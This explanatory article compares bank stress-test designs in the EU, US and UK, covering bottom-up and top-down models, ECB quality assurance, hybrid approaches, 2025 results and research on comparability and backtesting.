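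Even in the EBA's test, a bank can apply benchmarks supplied by the ECB instead of its own models. Banks that use their own models must describe them in a questionnaire, and the ECB has published a summary of the answers.

The methods vary widely. For loans to companies, about 40% of the models of default probability use regression, which estimates from past data how defaults moved with variables such as unemployment. Many of these models work with whole portfolios, whereas nearly two-thirds of the models of loss given default look at individual loans. For household loans, the largest international banks tend to prefer a formula known as the Vasicek model:

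stressed probability of default = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Z) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

Here p is the average probability of default over good and bad years. Z is the state of the economy, with 0 for an average year and −2 for a severe recession. The correlation ρ measures how closely borrowers' finances move together, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability.

Suppose p is 1% and Z is −2. The formula gives a stressed probability of 4.6% with a correlation of 0.15 and 3.7% with a correlation of 0.10. On €20 billion of loans with a 40% loss given default, the expected loss would be about €370 million in the first case and €300 million in the second.

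With so few recessions in its data, a bank could probably defend either correlation. It also has to decide how to turn the scenario's GDP and unemployment figures into a value for Z. Two banks with identical loans could therefore report different losses without breaking any rule. The Federal Reserve prevents this by using the same coefficients for every bank.

Banks also decide when a loan has become risky enough for stage 2, using the criteria from their own accounts, so the same loan might need a provision of €8,000 at one bank and €28,000 at another.

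The argument for this freedom is that a bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does, but the 2025 evidence is mixed. The scenario hit some industries much harder than others, with manufacturing and agriculture among the worst affected. Yet around half of the 96 banks had no models for individual industries and usually applied simple adjustments instead. The ECB found only a weak link between how hard the scenario hit an industry and how much the banks' projected default rates rose.

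Banks' forecasts of conduct losses, such as fines and compensation for mistreating customers, had a similar weakness. The EBA compared banks' baseline projections from the 2023 test with their actual losses in 2023 and 2024, and found that banks tended to underestimate losses in the second year. This comparison is unusually informative because nobody can check an adverse projection against events unless the adverse scenario happens.

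Many banks also make manual additions to their provisions, known as overlays, for risks that their models don't capture well. Overlays made up 8% of provisions at the start of the 2025 test. They may be sensible, but because they rest on judgement, they don't automatically grow when unemployment rises in the scenario. The ECB warns that overlays may therefore make projected losses less sensitive to the shock.

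### How the ECB challenges the figures

A good result can improve a bank's reputation with investors and reduce the capital its supervisor expects it to hold. Researchers have found signs that banks skew their projections to get better results. Checking and challenging banks' submissions, called quality assurance, is therefore a large part of the test.

At the ECB, this takes several months and has three cycles (Kok, Müller and Pancaro, 2019, *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking*).

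The ECB first checks whether the bank has followed the EBA's rules. It then compares the bank's projections with those of similar banks and with results from its own top-down models. The ECB uses these challenger models to judge the bank's figure rather than to produce the official one. Supervisors who deal with the bank all year add what they know about its business.

The ECB flags a bank's projection if it differs materially from the ECB's own view. After the first cycle, the bank must "comply or explain", which means either changing the figure or defending it with data and arguments. If a gap remains in the last cycle and the ECB finds the explanation insufficient, it asks the bank to comply with the ECB's view.

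For example, a bank might project losses of 4% on a €20 billion portfolio of consumer loans, while the ECB's model gives 6% and similar banks average 5.5%. The bank explains that the government guarantees a third of the loans. If the documents confirm this, the lower figure can stand, and the ECB has learned of a guarantee that its model left out. If the bank only says that it chooses its borrowers carefully, and has no default data from a past recession to support the claim, its projection will probably end up at or near 6%, which would increase its projected losses by about €400 million.

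In 2025 the ECB also sent staff on short visits to selected banks during the test. The ECB (2025) said it had paid particular attention to whether submissions were conservative enough, and announced deeper inspections of some banks after the test.

According to the ECB, the projected capital depletion of its 96 banks rose during quality assurance, from 3.08 percentage points in their first submissions to 3.96 points in the final results. More than a fifth of the final figure came from changes made during these checks. Judging by the ECB's other figures, one percentage point is worth about €90 billion for these banks, so the changes came to roughly €80 billion.

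The €80 billion is a net figure, and corrections can come from reporting errors and misread rules as well as from optimistic models, so it doesn't measure how far banks tried to make themselves look safer. But anyone who relied on the first submissions would have thought the banks noticeably safer than the final results suggest.

Some in the industry think the ECB goes too far. Alvarez & Marsal (2025), a consultancy, claims that the ECB forms a view in advance of how much capital each bank would lose, steers the checks towards that view and ignores the bank's own results. It adds that the test has so many constraints that banks learn nothing useful from it for managing their risks.

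Part of the first complaint would apply to any challenger model, since the ECB can't flag an odd figure without some idea of a normal one. The complaint would be more serious if the ECB rarely accepted good explanations. The test would then involve much more paperwork than a top-down one but otherwise be close to it, and banks would have little reason to build better models because they would end up with the ECB's number anyway.

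### What happens to the result

The EBA sets no pass mark. Supervisors use the results in their yearly review of each bank, which covers its capital, management and risk controls.

The ECB uses the projected capital depletion to help set the bank's Pillar 2 guidance, which is the capital it expects the bank to hold above its binding requirements to absorb losses in a crisis. This guidance is a recommendation, whereas the Federal Reserve's stress capital buffer is a requirement with automatic penalties.

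The ECB also scores banks on how accurate and punctual their data are and how well they respond to questions. Poor performance can affect a bank's governance score and, through it, the bank's binding requirements. The ECB can also impose sanctions in serious cases that management has failed to fix. A purely top-down test gives a supervisor less evidence of how well a bank handles its data and answers questions.

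### The 2025 results

The 64 banks in the 2025 test held about 75% of EU banking assets. In the adverse scenario, conflict and trade barriers push up energy prices and cause a long recession. EU GDP falls by 6.3% over three years and unemployment rises by 5.8 percentage points. Share prices halve in the first year, commercial property loses 29.5% of its value, and homes lose 15.7%.

The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 15.8% to 12.1%, a capital depletion of 3.7 points. The EBA breaks the change down as follows.

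| Driver | Effect on the CET1 ratio (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Net earnings before losses | +5.09 |
| Credit losses | −4.37 |
| Growth in risk-weighted assets | −1.16 |
| Market losses | −1.08 |
| Taxes and other items | −0.95 |
| Dividends and other payouts | −0.64 |
| Operational losses, including fines and lawsuits | −0.61 |

Credit losses lowered banks' capital ratios by far the most. Higher risk-weighted assets had the second-largest effect. They rose because borrowers who become more likely to default carry higher risk weights. In the Federal Reserve's test, risk-weighted assets hardly change.

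The fall was smaller than in the 2023 test, when the ratio dropped by 4.79 points under a similarly severe scenario. The EBA attributes the improvement mainly to higher profits at the start. Banks had earned unusually high interest income in 2024. This income fell by 18.8% in the first year of the scenario but still came to €945 billion over three years. As in the US test, a few good years before the test made banks look stronger in the hypothetical recession.

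Banks' results again varied widely around the average. One bank's ratio rose by 1.06 points, while another's fell by 12.63. No bank fell below the CET1 requirement set by its supervisor, although 17 would have faced limits on dividends and bonuses in at least one year.

The EBA's headline figure measures the fall in banks' capital ratios to the end of the third year, whereas the Federal Reserve uses the lowest point. For 31 of the 64 banks, the low point came before the end of the third year, so the headline figure understates their largest fall. The scenarios and time horizons also differ, so depletions of 3.7 points in Europe and 1.6 points in the 2026 US test do not show that American banks are safer.

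The ECB compared recent EU results, which generally show a fall of 3 to 5 points, with what happened to banks in past crises. It found the projections plausible, but losses in those crises were often larger, even though many of the banks received public money or shrank their balance sheets. So the many conservative rules don't necessarily make the overall result pessimistic.

### The design for 2027

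The 2027 test will keep the same basic structure. The EBA (2026) plans to include 63 banks from the EU and Norway, which together account for about 75% of the EU banking sector. Of these, 47 are from the euro area. Banks normally need at least €30 billion in assets to take part, and smaller participants can use simpler versions of some rules.

The main change is that banks will supply 55% fewer data points than in 2025, mostly because the test will use figures they already send to supervisors in regular reports. In the past, banks often had to report similar information twice under slightly different definitions, which took extra time and created inconsistencies that supervisors had to follow up.

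This simplification reduces the work of filling in templates more than the work of modelling. Banks will still have to project credit losses under the scenario, and supervisors will still have to challenge those projections. Using regular reports should make the starting figures easier to check, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a projected default rate is too low.

The draft also changes how banks project losses from the failure of a major trading partner. In 2025, each bank had to assume that three vulnerable counterparties would default. In 2027, each bank will have to assume two to five defaults, depending on how risky its portfolio is, and will follow a set procedure to pick the counterparties from its 40 largest exposures. A bank with riskier counterparties will face a harsher test, but the EBA will still set the rule.

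The test will include climate risk for the first time. Banks will estimate losses from physical damage, such as floods, and from the shift to a low-carbon economy, which could hurt borrowers that depend on fossil fuels. The EBA will keep these estimates in a separate module that doesn't affect the main capital results.

The EBA released the draft earlier than in previous rounds so that banks could prepare and comment. Its Board of Supervisors, which brings together the national supervisory authorities, has the final say on the method, so the caps and floors could still change before the test begins.

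## How can supervisor and bank models be combined, and whose number counts?

Few official tests are purely top-down or bottom-up. The Federal Reserve takes some inputs from banks' models, and the ECB uses its own models to challenge banks' projections. Other arrangements give both sets of models a formal role, but differ in the stage at which they combine the two and in who decides the figure that affects a bank's capital.

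| How the models meet | Example | Who calculates | Whose figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side models different items | EBA test since 2023 | Supervisors project fee and interest income; banks project most losses | The supervisor's for income; the bank's for losses, subject to challenge |
| Two separate results | US supervisory and company-run tests | The Federal Reserve and the banks each run a whole test | The Federal Reserve's |
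| One result from two estimates | Bank of England test, 2025 | Both | The Bank of England's, after weighing both |
| Full tests alternate with lighter ones | Bank of England cycle since 2025 | Both in full-test years; mainly the Bank of England in between | The Bank of England's, but only the full test normally gives published results for each bank |
| Supervisors extend a finished bottom-up test | ECB extension, 2025 | Banks first, then the ECB | The original result for each bank; the extension informs system-wide policy |

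### Supervisors project some items and banks the rest

Until 2023, banks in the EBA's test projected their own net fee and commission income. This is what they earn from services such as payments, advice and asset management, minus the fees they pay to others. Supervisors began projecting it with a model that year, and did the same for net interest income in 2025.

The EBA's *Discussion paper on the future changes to the EU-wide stress test* (2020) named interest income, fee income and credit losses as items that supervisors could soon model themselves. If a supervisor's model supplies the figure, there is no optimistic projection for the bank to defend or the supervisor to check.

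Projections of fee income are fairly easy for a supervisor to take over. Fee income appears in banks' accounts, and the supervisor can use many banks' histories to estimate how it moves with the economy. A bank probably has less private knowledge about its future fees than about its borrowers.

The bank supplies its starting point and past income, but no projection, and the supervisor's model turns the scenario into a path for that income. A very simple version, with invented coefficients, might be:

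growth in fee income = 0.5 × GDP growth + 0.15 × change in share prices

Suppose a bank earned €2 billion in fees last year, and the scenario has GDP falling by 3% and share prices by 50%. The formula would cut fee income by 1.5% for GDP and 7.5% for share prices, a total of 9%, to €1.82 billion. The bank might expect a smaller fall because most of its fees come from current accounts, which customers keep in a recession, but it could not enter a higher figure. A bank that earns mainly account fees and one that mainly manages share portfolios would both lose 9%. A supervisor could add the mix of fees to the model, but would then need more data from every bank.

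For interest income, banks report the volumes, rates and maturities of their loans and funding, and common formulas reprice them as interest rates change.

These are large items. In the 2025 test, a 10% error in the interest income formulas would have changed the pre-tax result by almost €95 billion, about a quarter of all credit losses. The EBA had also named credit losses as a candidate, but supervisors have left them mainly to the banks.

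### Two results for the same scenario

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires both the Federal Reserve and the largest banks to run stress tests. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold for the banks' own tests from $10 billion in assets to $250 billion.

The banks use the Federal Reserve's scenario and publish a summary of their results. The EBA noted that the Federal Reserve publishes the same limited set of figures for every bank, while the banks' own summaries vary in content.

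Only the Federal Reserve's result is used directly to set the bank's stress capital buffer requirement. The bank's own test may still help its managers, and it shows supervisors how the bank models its risks.

In 2020 the EBA proposed two results for Europe as well, with a larger public role for the bank's figure. One reason was confusion about who owned the existing result. Supervisors could override a bank's projections during their checks, and the bank then had to confirm the figures before publication even if it disagreed with them.

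The EBA also wanted the test to cost less, produce more realistic projections and link more clearly to capital guidance. It proposed splitting the test into two "legs".

| | Supervisory leg | Bank leg |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and starting data | Common to both | Common to both |
| Method | Constraints similar to the existing ones, perhaps with more supervisory models | Banks could drop some constraints if they explained why |
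| Checks | Supervisors challenge the projections and can change them without the bank's consent | Supervisors check only the starting data |
| Publication | Capital depletion and its main drivers | Detailed figures for each bank |
| Use | Sets Pillar 2 guidance | Informs investors |

Suppose that, under this plan, the supervisory leg showed a fall of 5 percentage points and the bank leg a fall of 3.5. The bank would have to publish the effect of each constraint it had dropped. It might attribute 0.8 points to planned cost cuts and 0.5 points to borrowers who start paying again. The remaining 0.2 points might come from supervisors' adjustments, which the bank would not have to explain.

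The EBA considered two simpler options. A fully top-down test would have cost banks less, but supervisors did not yet have good enough models for every risk, and banks would have been less involved in finding risks. If each bank and its supervisor had negotiated a single figure, there would have been no need to publish two answers, but they would have needed many more rounds of discussion.

Under the plan, investors would get the most detail on the projections that no supervisor had checked, which the EBA listed as a risk. The EBA hoped analysts would expose optimistic banks, but acknowledged that the bank leg would lose its value if analysts did not examine the projections closely enough.

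Banks disliked the plan even though it offered them more freedom. The European Banking Federation complained in its *EBF response to the EBA discussion paper* (2020) that banks would have to run three complex tests, one for each leg and one for their regular internal assessment of capital. It also argued that US investors look only at the supervisory result because it is binding. If European investors did the same, publishing the bank leg would put little pressure on banks to be honest.

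The German Banking Industry Committee, which represents about 1,700 banks through their associations, objected more sharply in its *Comments on EBA’s Discussion Paper* (2020). It warned that investors would get two answers to the same question and no good way to choose between them. It called the bank leg a "bogus claim" because banks would still have to follow the EBA's method on key points. It added that banks could already publish their own estimates but had not done so because the differences were so hard to explain.

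The committee expected the reconciliation to take longer than the two tests, since a bank would need at least one extra run for each constraint it dropped. It also asked whether supervisors' models would be validated as strictly as banks' models. This is a fair question about any hybrid, because a supervisor that overrules a bank with an untested model may replace a good estimate with a worse one.

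Both associations preferred to keep the existing test but with fewer constraints. The European Banking Federation suggested starting from each bank's internal stress-testing models. A short list of constraints would apply to all banks, and further ones only to banks that could not show their models were good enough. This would reward good modelling, but supervisors would have to judge dozens of banks' models before the test began.

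The associations represented banks that stood to gain from looser rules, so their claim that the constraints made results unrealistic deserves somewhat less weight. Their objection to publishing two answers doesn't depend on that interest, and the EBA itself had raised much the same problem.

The EBA kept one published result per bank instead of adopting the two legs. It moved the modelling of fee income, and then interest income, from banks to supervisors. The 2020 paper had described this gradual approach as one way to run the supervisory leg.

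### One result from two sets of estimates

The Bank of England asks banks for a full set of projections, makes its own estimates, and uses both to reach a single result. Its 2025 test covered Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and Standard Chartered, which provide about 75% of the banking sector's lending to UK households and businesses.

Under the Bank of England's guidance for participants, *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), banks use their own methods to turn the scenario into loan losses and risk-weighted assets over five years. Their balance sheets can change in line with their plans, unlike in the EBA's test. But a bank's market share in the main categories of UK lending must stay at or above its level at the end of 2024, so it can't improve its capital ratio by giving up UK business.

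Banks had to submit their projections by June 23, 2025, and Bank of England staff separately assessed the effect of the scenario on each bank. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) explains that banks' models give an in-depth view of each bank, while the central bank's models allow comparison between banks. Staff then used both to adjust the banks' projections. The supervisor had the final say, because the bank-by-bank results needed approval from the Prudential Regulation Committee, the Bank of England body responsible for supervising banks.

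The scenario was a shock to world energy supplies and trade, in which UK GDP fell by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5%, and central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. The Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario did not cover this kind of recession, because interest rates fell in it.

| Bank | Starting CET1 ratio | Lowest CET1 ratio | Fall (percentage points) | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
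| Barclays | 13.5% | 9.3% | 4.2 | 7.2% |
| HSBC | 14.9% | 11.9% | 3.0 | 5.8% |
| Lloyds | 14.2% | 10.9% | 3.3 | 5.9% |
| Nationwide | 19.5% | 14.5% | 5.0 | 6.5% |
| NatWest | 13.6% | 11.1% | 2.5 | 6.0% |
| Santander UK | 14.8% | 10.3% | 4.5 | 6.9% |
| Standard Chartered | 14.2% | 9.8% | 4.4 | 6.1% |
| All seven | 14.5% | 11.0% | 3.5 | 6.2% |

Nationwide had the largest fall but still ended 8 points above its minimum. Barclays came closest to its minimum, ending 2.1 points above it. The Bank of England did not require any bank to strengthen its capital.

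Loan losses over the five years came to £112 billion. By the low point in the first year, they had reduced the combined ratio by 3.3 points. Rising interest rates also cut the value of the bonds that banks hold as a reserve of liquid assets, which cost them £15.5 billion, but increased their interest income.

How much that income rises depends on how quickly banks raise the rates they pay savers. A bank working alone could assume that its savers would accept low rates, or that it would win deposits from its rivals, but the seven banks can't all gain deposits from one another. The Bank of England therefore made a single judgement for all of them, that about 70% of the increase in its policy rate would reach sterling savers within a year.

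The Bank of England estimates that changing this share by 10 percentage points would move the combined CET1 ratio by around 0.15 percentage points at its low point. Banks passed on 80% to 90% in the later stages of the last rise in interest rates. At 85%, the lowest ratio would have been about 10.8% instead of 11.0%. This change would not have altered the overall verdict, although the effect is larger for banks that rely on UK deposits.

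The Bank of England also lowered its projected loss rate on UK credit cards and other consumer loans to 23.3%, from 27.2% in its previous full test. At the old rate, losses would have been about £5 billion higher. Part of the drop came from milder inflation in the new scenario, and part from the decision to allow lower loss rates after a review of past judgements and recent evidence.

Banks can also propose management actions, such as cutting dividends, bonuses or costs. The Bank of England decides whether each one would be realistic in the scenario. The actions it accepted reduced the combined fall from 4.3 to 3.5 points, so its decisions affected the result more than the assumption about savers did.

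This method can take account of facts that a standard model would miss, but it is hard for outsiders to check. The results table gives only final figures, so a reader can't tell how much of Barclays' 4.2-point fall came from its own models and how much the Bank of England added or removed.

The authorities also rely on judgement when they use the test to help set capital buffers for the whole system and for individual banks. Unlike in the United States, no formula turns a projected fall in capital into a requirement.

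### Full tests in alternate years

A full Bank of England test takes 11 months. Until 2024, the Bank normally planned to run one every year, with exceptions such as the pandemic. It now plans one every other year, starting in 2025, because banks have much more capital than when the tests began. As of 2024, it had not asked any participating bank for a plan to raise capital because of a test since 2016.

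In the years between, the Bank of England may run a desk-based test, which relies mainly on its own models and estimates. Its staff don't have to wait for banks' projections and can try several scenarios. The 2024 test used two scenarios and helped the Bank decide how much extra capital the banking system as a whole should hold.

In 2020, when the pandemic made speed most important, Bank of England staff gave officials a quick estimate by running a reverse stress test. This kind of test starts from a given loss of capital and works out how bad the economy would have to be to cause it. In 2021 the Bank ran a slower test in which banks took part, partly to check whether it could still rely on its 2020 judgement.

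A desk-based test has less depth because banks don't contribute their own estimates, and banks learn less about their own risks from it. For these reasons, the Bank of England does not expect to publish results for individual banks. It can ask banks for limited help, or use the stress tests they already run for their internal capital assessments.

Alternating full tests with desk-based exercises could also improve the supervisor's models. In a full test, staff can compare their estimates with the banks' submissions and correct weaknesses before the next desk-based exercise. But if a new kind of lending grows quickly between full tests, staff might not notice for a year or more that a model is outdated.

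The two-year cycle was still in place in October 2026, according to the Bank of England's guide *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*. From 2027, full and desk-based tests will use the same data templates, which should make the two easier to compare. Desk-based tests will still need data from the banks.

### Adding effects that no bank can model alone

The EBA's test leaves out much of how banks affect one another and the economy. Suppose 20 banks each plan to sell €2 billion of the same bonds in a crisis. Each might assume it could sell at close to the current price. But if they all sold at once, the price might fall by 10%, and every bank would also lose money on the bonds it kept.

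No single bank has the data to estimate such losses, but the ECB can try. In November 2025 it published studies that started from the banks' results and data in that year's EU-wide test and used top-down models to add further effects. *Beyond the single bank* (Rodriguez d’Acri and Shaw, 2025) gives an overview.

*Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) examines how losses spread between banks, insurers and investment funds as they adjust their holdings. This contagion lowered banks' CET1 ratios by a further 0.29 percentage points on average in the first quarter of the scenario. The average is small because most banks hedge against market moves, but those with weaker hedges can lose considerably more.

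Couaillier, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating dynamic balance sheet reactions and macroprudential policy*, dropped the assumption that banks' balance sheets stay fixed. When banks in their model can cut lending to protect their capital ratios, the ratios improve only slightly, but households and companies get less credit, which deepens the recession. Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's vice-president, summarised the findings and said GDP is about 2 percentage points lower after three years than it would otherwise be (de Guindos (2025), in *Stress testing at the ECB*).

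The authorities could soften this effect by lowering capital buffers at the start of the crisis, which would give banks less reason to cut lending. In the simulation, this helped only modestly because the buffers that authorities can release are fairly small.

The ECB also added climate risks. The cost of moving to a low-carbon economy and flood damage each increased losses by 0.7 to 0.8 points. Both effects fell on different banks from those that did worst in the EBA's test. Smaller banks were hit harder in the original test, and larger banks in the contagion simulation.

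The extensions raised capital depletion only slightly, and it remained below the result of the 2023 test. The increase was small because the ECB added losses from climate and contagion but subtracted the benefit of relaxing some of the EBA's conservative rules and letting banks shrink. Someone who thinks those rules make up for banks' optimism would subtract less. The extensions also use the same scenario and build on the banks' data, so mistakes in either can carry over.

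The ECB's additions are meant to inform decisions about the whole system, such as how large buffers should be in good times, and do not replace any bank's official result. De Guindos accepts that top-down models may be less precise than banks' own models, but values them because they can cover more risks without requiring further projections from banks.

### Does a hybrid get the best of both designs?

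The appeal of a hybrid is that it might combine the consistency of a supervisor's models with a bank's knowledge of its own business. Whether it does depends on how much weight each estimate gets:

final figure = w × supervisor's estimate + (1 − w) × bank's estimate

Suppose a bank projects a capital depletion of 3 percentage points and the supervisor projects 5. The test is in effect top-down if the supervisor always imposes its own figure (w = 1, result 5) and bottom-up if it never does (w = 0, result 3), however many models the supervisor has run.

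Setting w at one half gives an estimate of 4. The bank's figure may be lower because it has bought insurance that the supervisor's model ignores, in which case the bank's 3 is about right, or because the bank is too optimistic, in which case the supervisor's 5 is about right. The average is wrong in both cases. A hybrid improves on a single model only if the supervisor can tell the two cases apart and change the weight accordingly.

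The weight is 1 for fee income in the EBA's test, so that item is top-down even though the test as a whole is mainly bottom-up. The weight is also 1 for the US stress capital buffer, although banks there also run their own tests. The Bank of England does not publish its weights, which probably vary from item to item.

Part of the calculation is possible for the ECB's 2025 checks. The banks' projected depletion rose by 0.88 points, from 3.08 in their first submissions to 3.96 in the final results. If the ECB's own models had given 4.0 points, the implied weight on the ECB's figure would be 0.88 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.96. If they had given 5.0, the weight would be 0.88 ÷ 1.92, or about 0.46. The same correction could therefore come from a supervisor that nearly always prevails or from one that often accepts the bank's explanation.

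Even this calculation could mislead, because banks that expect the supervisor to overrule them may submit figures close to the ones they think it wants. The supervisor would then make only small corrections, although its view had largely determined the result.

Banks' projections can still be useful when the supervisor's figure is always the official one. If several banks project lower losses than the supervisor does on the same type of loan, and can support their projections with evidence, the supervisor can correct its model so that the banks' knowledge affects the official result of the next test.

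## Which design gives comparable results, and which captures the individual bank?

A stress test is comparable if banks with equal risks get equal results, and it captures firm-specific detail if its results differ when banks' risks differ. Using a single model for all banks, as the Federal Reserve's test does, helps make results comparable but can hide differences in risk between banks.

Glasserman and Li (2022), in *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?*, define a condition they call equal treatment. Write g(x, s) for the loss rate that a model projects for bank s when its portfolio data are x. The model satisfies equal treatment if

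g(x, s) = g(x, s′) for every x and every pair of banks s and s′

Changing the bank's name without changing its data makes no difference to the result. This condition fits the comparability principle in the Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement*, but it concerns the data rather than the risk itself. Two banks can have the same data x and very different losses if x leaves out something important.

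### Two banks with the same data

Suppose banks A and B each have loans of 100, risk-weighted assets of 70 and capital of 9.8, which gives both a capital ratio of 14%. The example leaves out income and tax. In the stress scenario, A would actually lose 4 and B 7, because B lends more carelessly in ways the supervisor's data do not show.

A common model estimates a loss of 5.5 for each bank. If each bank uses its own model instead, both report a loss of 4, which is correct for A and much too low for B. The last column of the table shows the sum of the two banks' absolute errors.

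| | Loss at A | Ratio at A | Loss at B | Ratio at B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 4 | 8.3% | 7 | 4.0% | – |
| Common model | 5.5 | 6.1% | 5.5 | 6.1% | 3 |
| Each bank's own model | 4 | 8.3% | 4 | 8.3% | 3 |
| Own models after a successful challenge | 4 | 8.3% | 5.5 | 6.1% | 1.5 |

The common model and the banks' own models both rank the banks equal, and both have a total error of 3. Neither shows that bank B would end up below the 4.5% minimum.

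In the last row, the supervisor has asked both banks to justify their figures. A can show how its borrowers behaved in an earlier recession, so the supervisor accepts its figure of 4. B has no such evidence, so the supervisor replaces its figure with 5.5. The total error falls to 1.5, and the test now ranks A above B.

As with other hybrids, this gain depends on the supervisor's ability to judge the evidence. Let p be the probability that the supervisor accepts A's figure, and q the probability that it accepts B's. A's error is 1.5 if the supervisor rejects its figure and zero otherwise. B's error is 3 if the supervisor accepts its figure and 1.5 otherwise. So:

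expected total error = 1.5 × (1 − p) + 3q + 1.5 × (1 − q) = 3 − 1.5 × (p − q)

A perfect judge has p = 1 and q = 0, which gives an error of 1.5. A supervisor that accepts every explanation, rejects every explanation or tosses a coin has p = q, and the error stays at 3. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the error is 2.25, so the challenge achieves half of the possible reduction. If B's staff write better documents than A's, q could exceed p, and the challenge would increase the error.

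Even the successful challenge makes the projected total less accurate. The two banks' true losses add up to 11, and the common model projects exactly that because its errors cancel out. After the challenge, the projected total falls to 9.5. The common figure of 5.5 was an average of a good bank and a bad one, so once the supervisor learns that A is better than average, it should conclude that B is worse. With 30 banks, the supervisor could not work out each remaining bank's loss this way, but it could raise the common loss rate for those without good evidence. If it only lowers figures, the banking system will look safer than it is.

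### When a common model misjudges an unusual bank

Real banks have said they are in A's position. Since 2020, US banks have been able to ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider their stress capital buffers, and five did so that year. According to Glasserman and Li, Goldman Sachs claimed that the Fed's models did not account for information about the quality of its mortgage loans. Regions Financial said the same of its hedges against interest-rate risk, and Citizens Financial of agreements under which others share its losses on retail loans.

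The Federal Reserve rejected all five requests. It told Goldman Sachs that it would keep to its industry-level models and would not modify the results.

This refusal is reasonable because if only one bank has a feature, adding it to the model is much like adding the bank's name. The supervisor can't learn from other banks how much the feature matters in a recession, so it has to rely on that bank's own short history. Banks also have little reason to point out features that would increase their projected losses.

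But the banks' complaint has some basis. The US test covers card lenders, investment banks, regional lenders and custody banks, which mainly look after other investors' securities. One set of coefficients is unlikely to suit them all equally well. The later extension of the credit card model to more loss-sharing agreements added detail while still treating banks equally. However, this approach works only for features that the supervisor can define and collect data on. Glasserman and Li note that the quality of a bank's IT systems or its culture may also affect its losses, but supervisors have to deal with those outside the stress test.

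A common model can also penalise a bank for another bank's weaknesses. Glasserman and Li describe a bank that lends heavily to energy companies and has outdated IT, so it monitors its borrowers poorly and loses a lot in downturns. A model with no data on IT may attribute the losses to energy lending and then overestimate losses at other banks that lend to energy companies.

Suppose Bank C had 8% of its loans in energy in one downturn and 12% in another, and lost 3% of its loans both times. Bank D, with the outdated IT, had 28% and 32% in energy, and lost 7% both times. Within each bank, the share of energy loans made no difference to losses. But in a regression that pools the four observations, losses rise by about 0.19 percentage points for each extra percentage point of energy lending. For a well-run third bank with 30% of its loans in energy, the regression would project a loss of 6.9%,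 even if the bank's true loss were 3%.

To correct this, Glasserman and Li recommend that the supervisor estimate the model with a separate constant for each bank, which absorbs the general difference between C and D, and then discard those constants when making projections. In the example, the effect of energy lending drops to zero and every bank gets the average loss of 5%. The third bank's projection is closer to the truth, but the projections for C and D are each wrong by 2 points, whereas the pooled regression was nearly right about both.

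There is a trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment. Glasserman and Li show that, in their setting, a model can have a lower average error than the corrected model only by using portfolio data as a proxy for the bank's identity. When they applied both methods to public data on four types of loan, the estimates could differ materially. The Federal Reserve has much more detailed data, so the effect on its results could be larger or smaller.

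Glasserman and Li also considered a stricter idea of fairness, which requires projected losses to follow the same distribution at every bank. The model would then measure each portfolio against what is normal for that bank. A card lender with a typical card portfolio would get the same projection as a mortgage lender with a typical mortgage portfolio, even though card losses are far higher. They reject this approach because it removes differences in risk that a stress test should show.

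### How far apart acceptable models can be

Gross and Población (2015), in the ECB working paper *A false sense of security in applying handpicked equations*, estimated how far results could differ when banks choose their own models.

The study took 11 economic variables, such as GDP growth, unemployment and interest rates, and built equations from combinations of up to four of them. Each equation predicts how close a country's companies are to default. This gave 562 equations for most of the 18 countries, and all of them met basic statistical standards. A bank could have defended choosing almost any of them.

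Gross and Población then applied the scenario from the 2014 EU-wide test to the corporate loans of 108 banks. As a benchmark, they used Bayesian model averaging, which averages the equations, giving more weight to those that fit past data better and none to those that contradict economic theory. They compared this average with single equations from the optimistic and pessimistic ends of the range.

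| Choice of equation | Average CET1 ratio compared with the benchmark (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | +2.8 |
| Optimistic, but default risk must rise under stress | +1.7 |
| Pessimistic | −3.2 |

The last two rows are 4.9 points apart. In the official 2014 test, the average CET1 ratio fell by about 3 points under the same scenario. So the choice between two defensible equations for one type of loan could change the ratio by more than the whole projected fall. The equation in the second row raised the ratio by 5.2 points in the Netherlands but by about 0.8 in Germany.

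These figures measure how much the models disagree and can't show which one is right. The simulation also left out most income, and Gross and Población deliberately chose equations near the ends of the range, so typical differences between banks would be smaller. But real banks faced this problem, because virtually all of them used single equations in 2014. The ECB averaged across models for its own benchmarks that year, and Gross and Población suggest that banks could do the same. Averaging makes an extreme result less likely, whether a bank would have chosen the extreme equation by accident or on purpose.

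### Did the projections match later losses?

The most direct way to settle which model is right, comparing its projections with what the banks actually lose, is rarely possible because adverse scenarios almost never happen as written. *Back-testing European stress tests* (Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon, 2017) offers a way around this for the 2014 test, which covered 123 banks.

Each bank had projected its losses under both a baseline and an adverse scenario, so the difference between the two shows how sensitive its losses are to the economy. Suppose a bank projected losses of 0.4% with GDP growth of 2%, and 1.0% with growth of −1%. Each percentage point less growth then adds about 0.2 percentage points to losses. If growth turned out to be 1.5%, the bank's projections would imply a loss of about 0.5%, which an outsider can compare with the loss in its accounts.

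Camara and colleagues did this with a more flexible formula, which combined growth, inflation and unemployment into one economic factor and let its effect vary by bank, country and type of loan. They then put in what actually happened in 2014 and 2015.

The projections contained useful information. The estimated sensitivities explained 43% of the differences between actual losses and the banks' baseline projections in 2014, and 21% in 2015. A bank's shares also tended to do worse on days when economic news implied higher losses for it under these estimates. Large banks did not systematically predict lower losses than small ones, and government-owned banks were, if anything, slightly too pessimistic.

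But banks from countries with weak banking systems, most clearly Italy, tended to lose more relative to their projections than other banks did, so their results, like bank B's, looked better than they should have. The bias was modest, but it occurred where accurate warnings would have mattered most.

The backtest provides little evidence about accuracy in a deep recession, because GDP growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly higher than in the baseline scenario. Camara and colleagues also left out 32 banks that had received state support, because the test allowed those banks to use different assumptions. Supervisors had already checked the published projections, so the results are evidence for a constrained bottom-up test with quality assurance, not for banks' models on their own.

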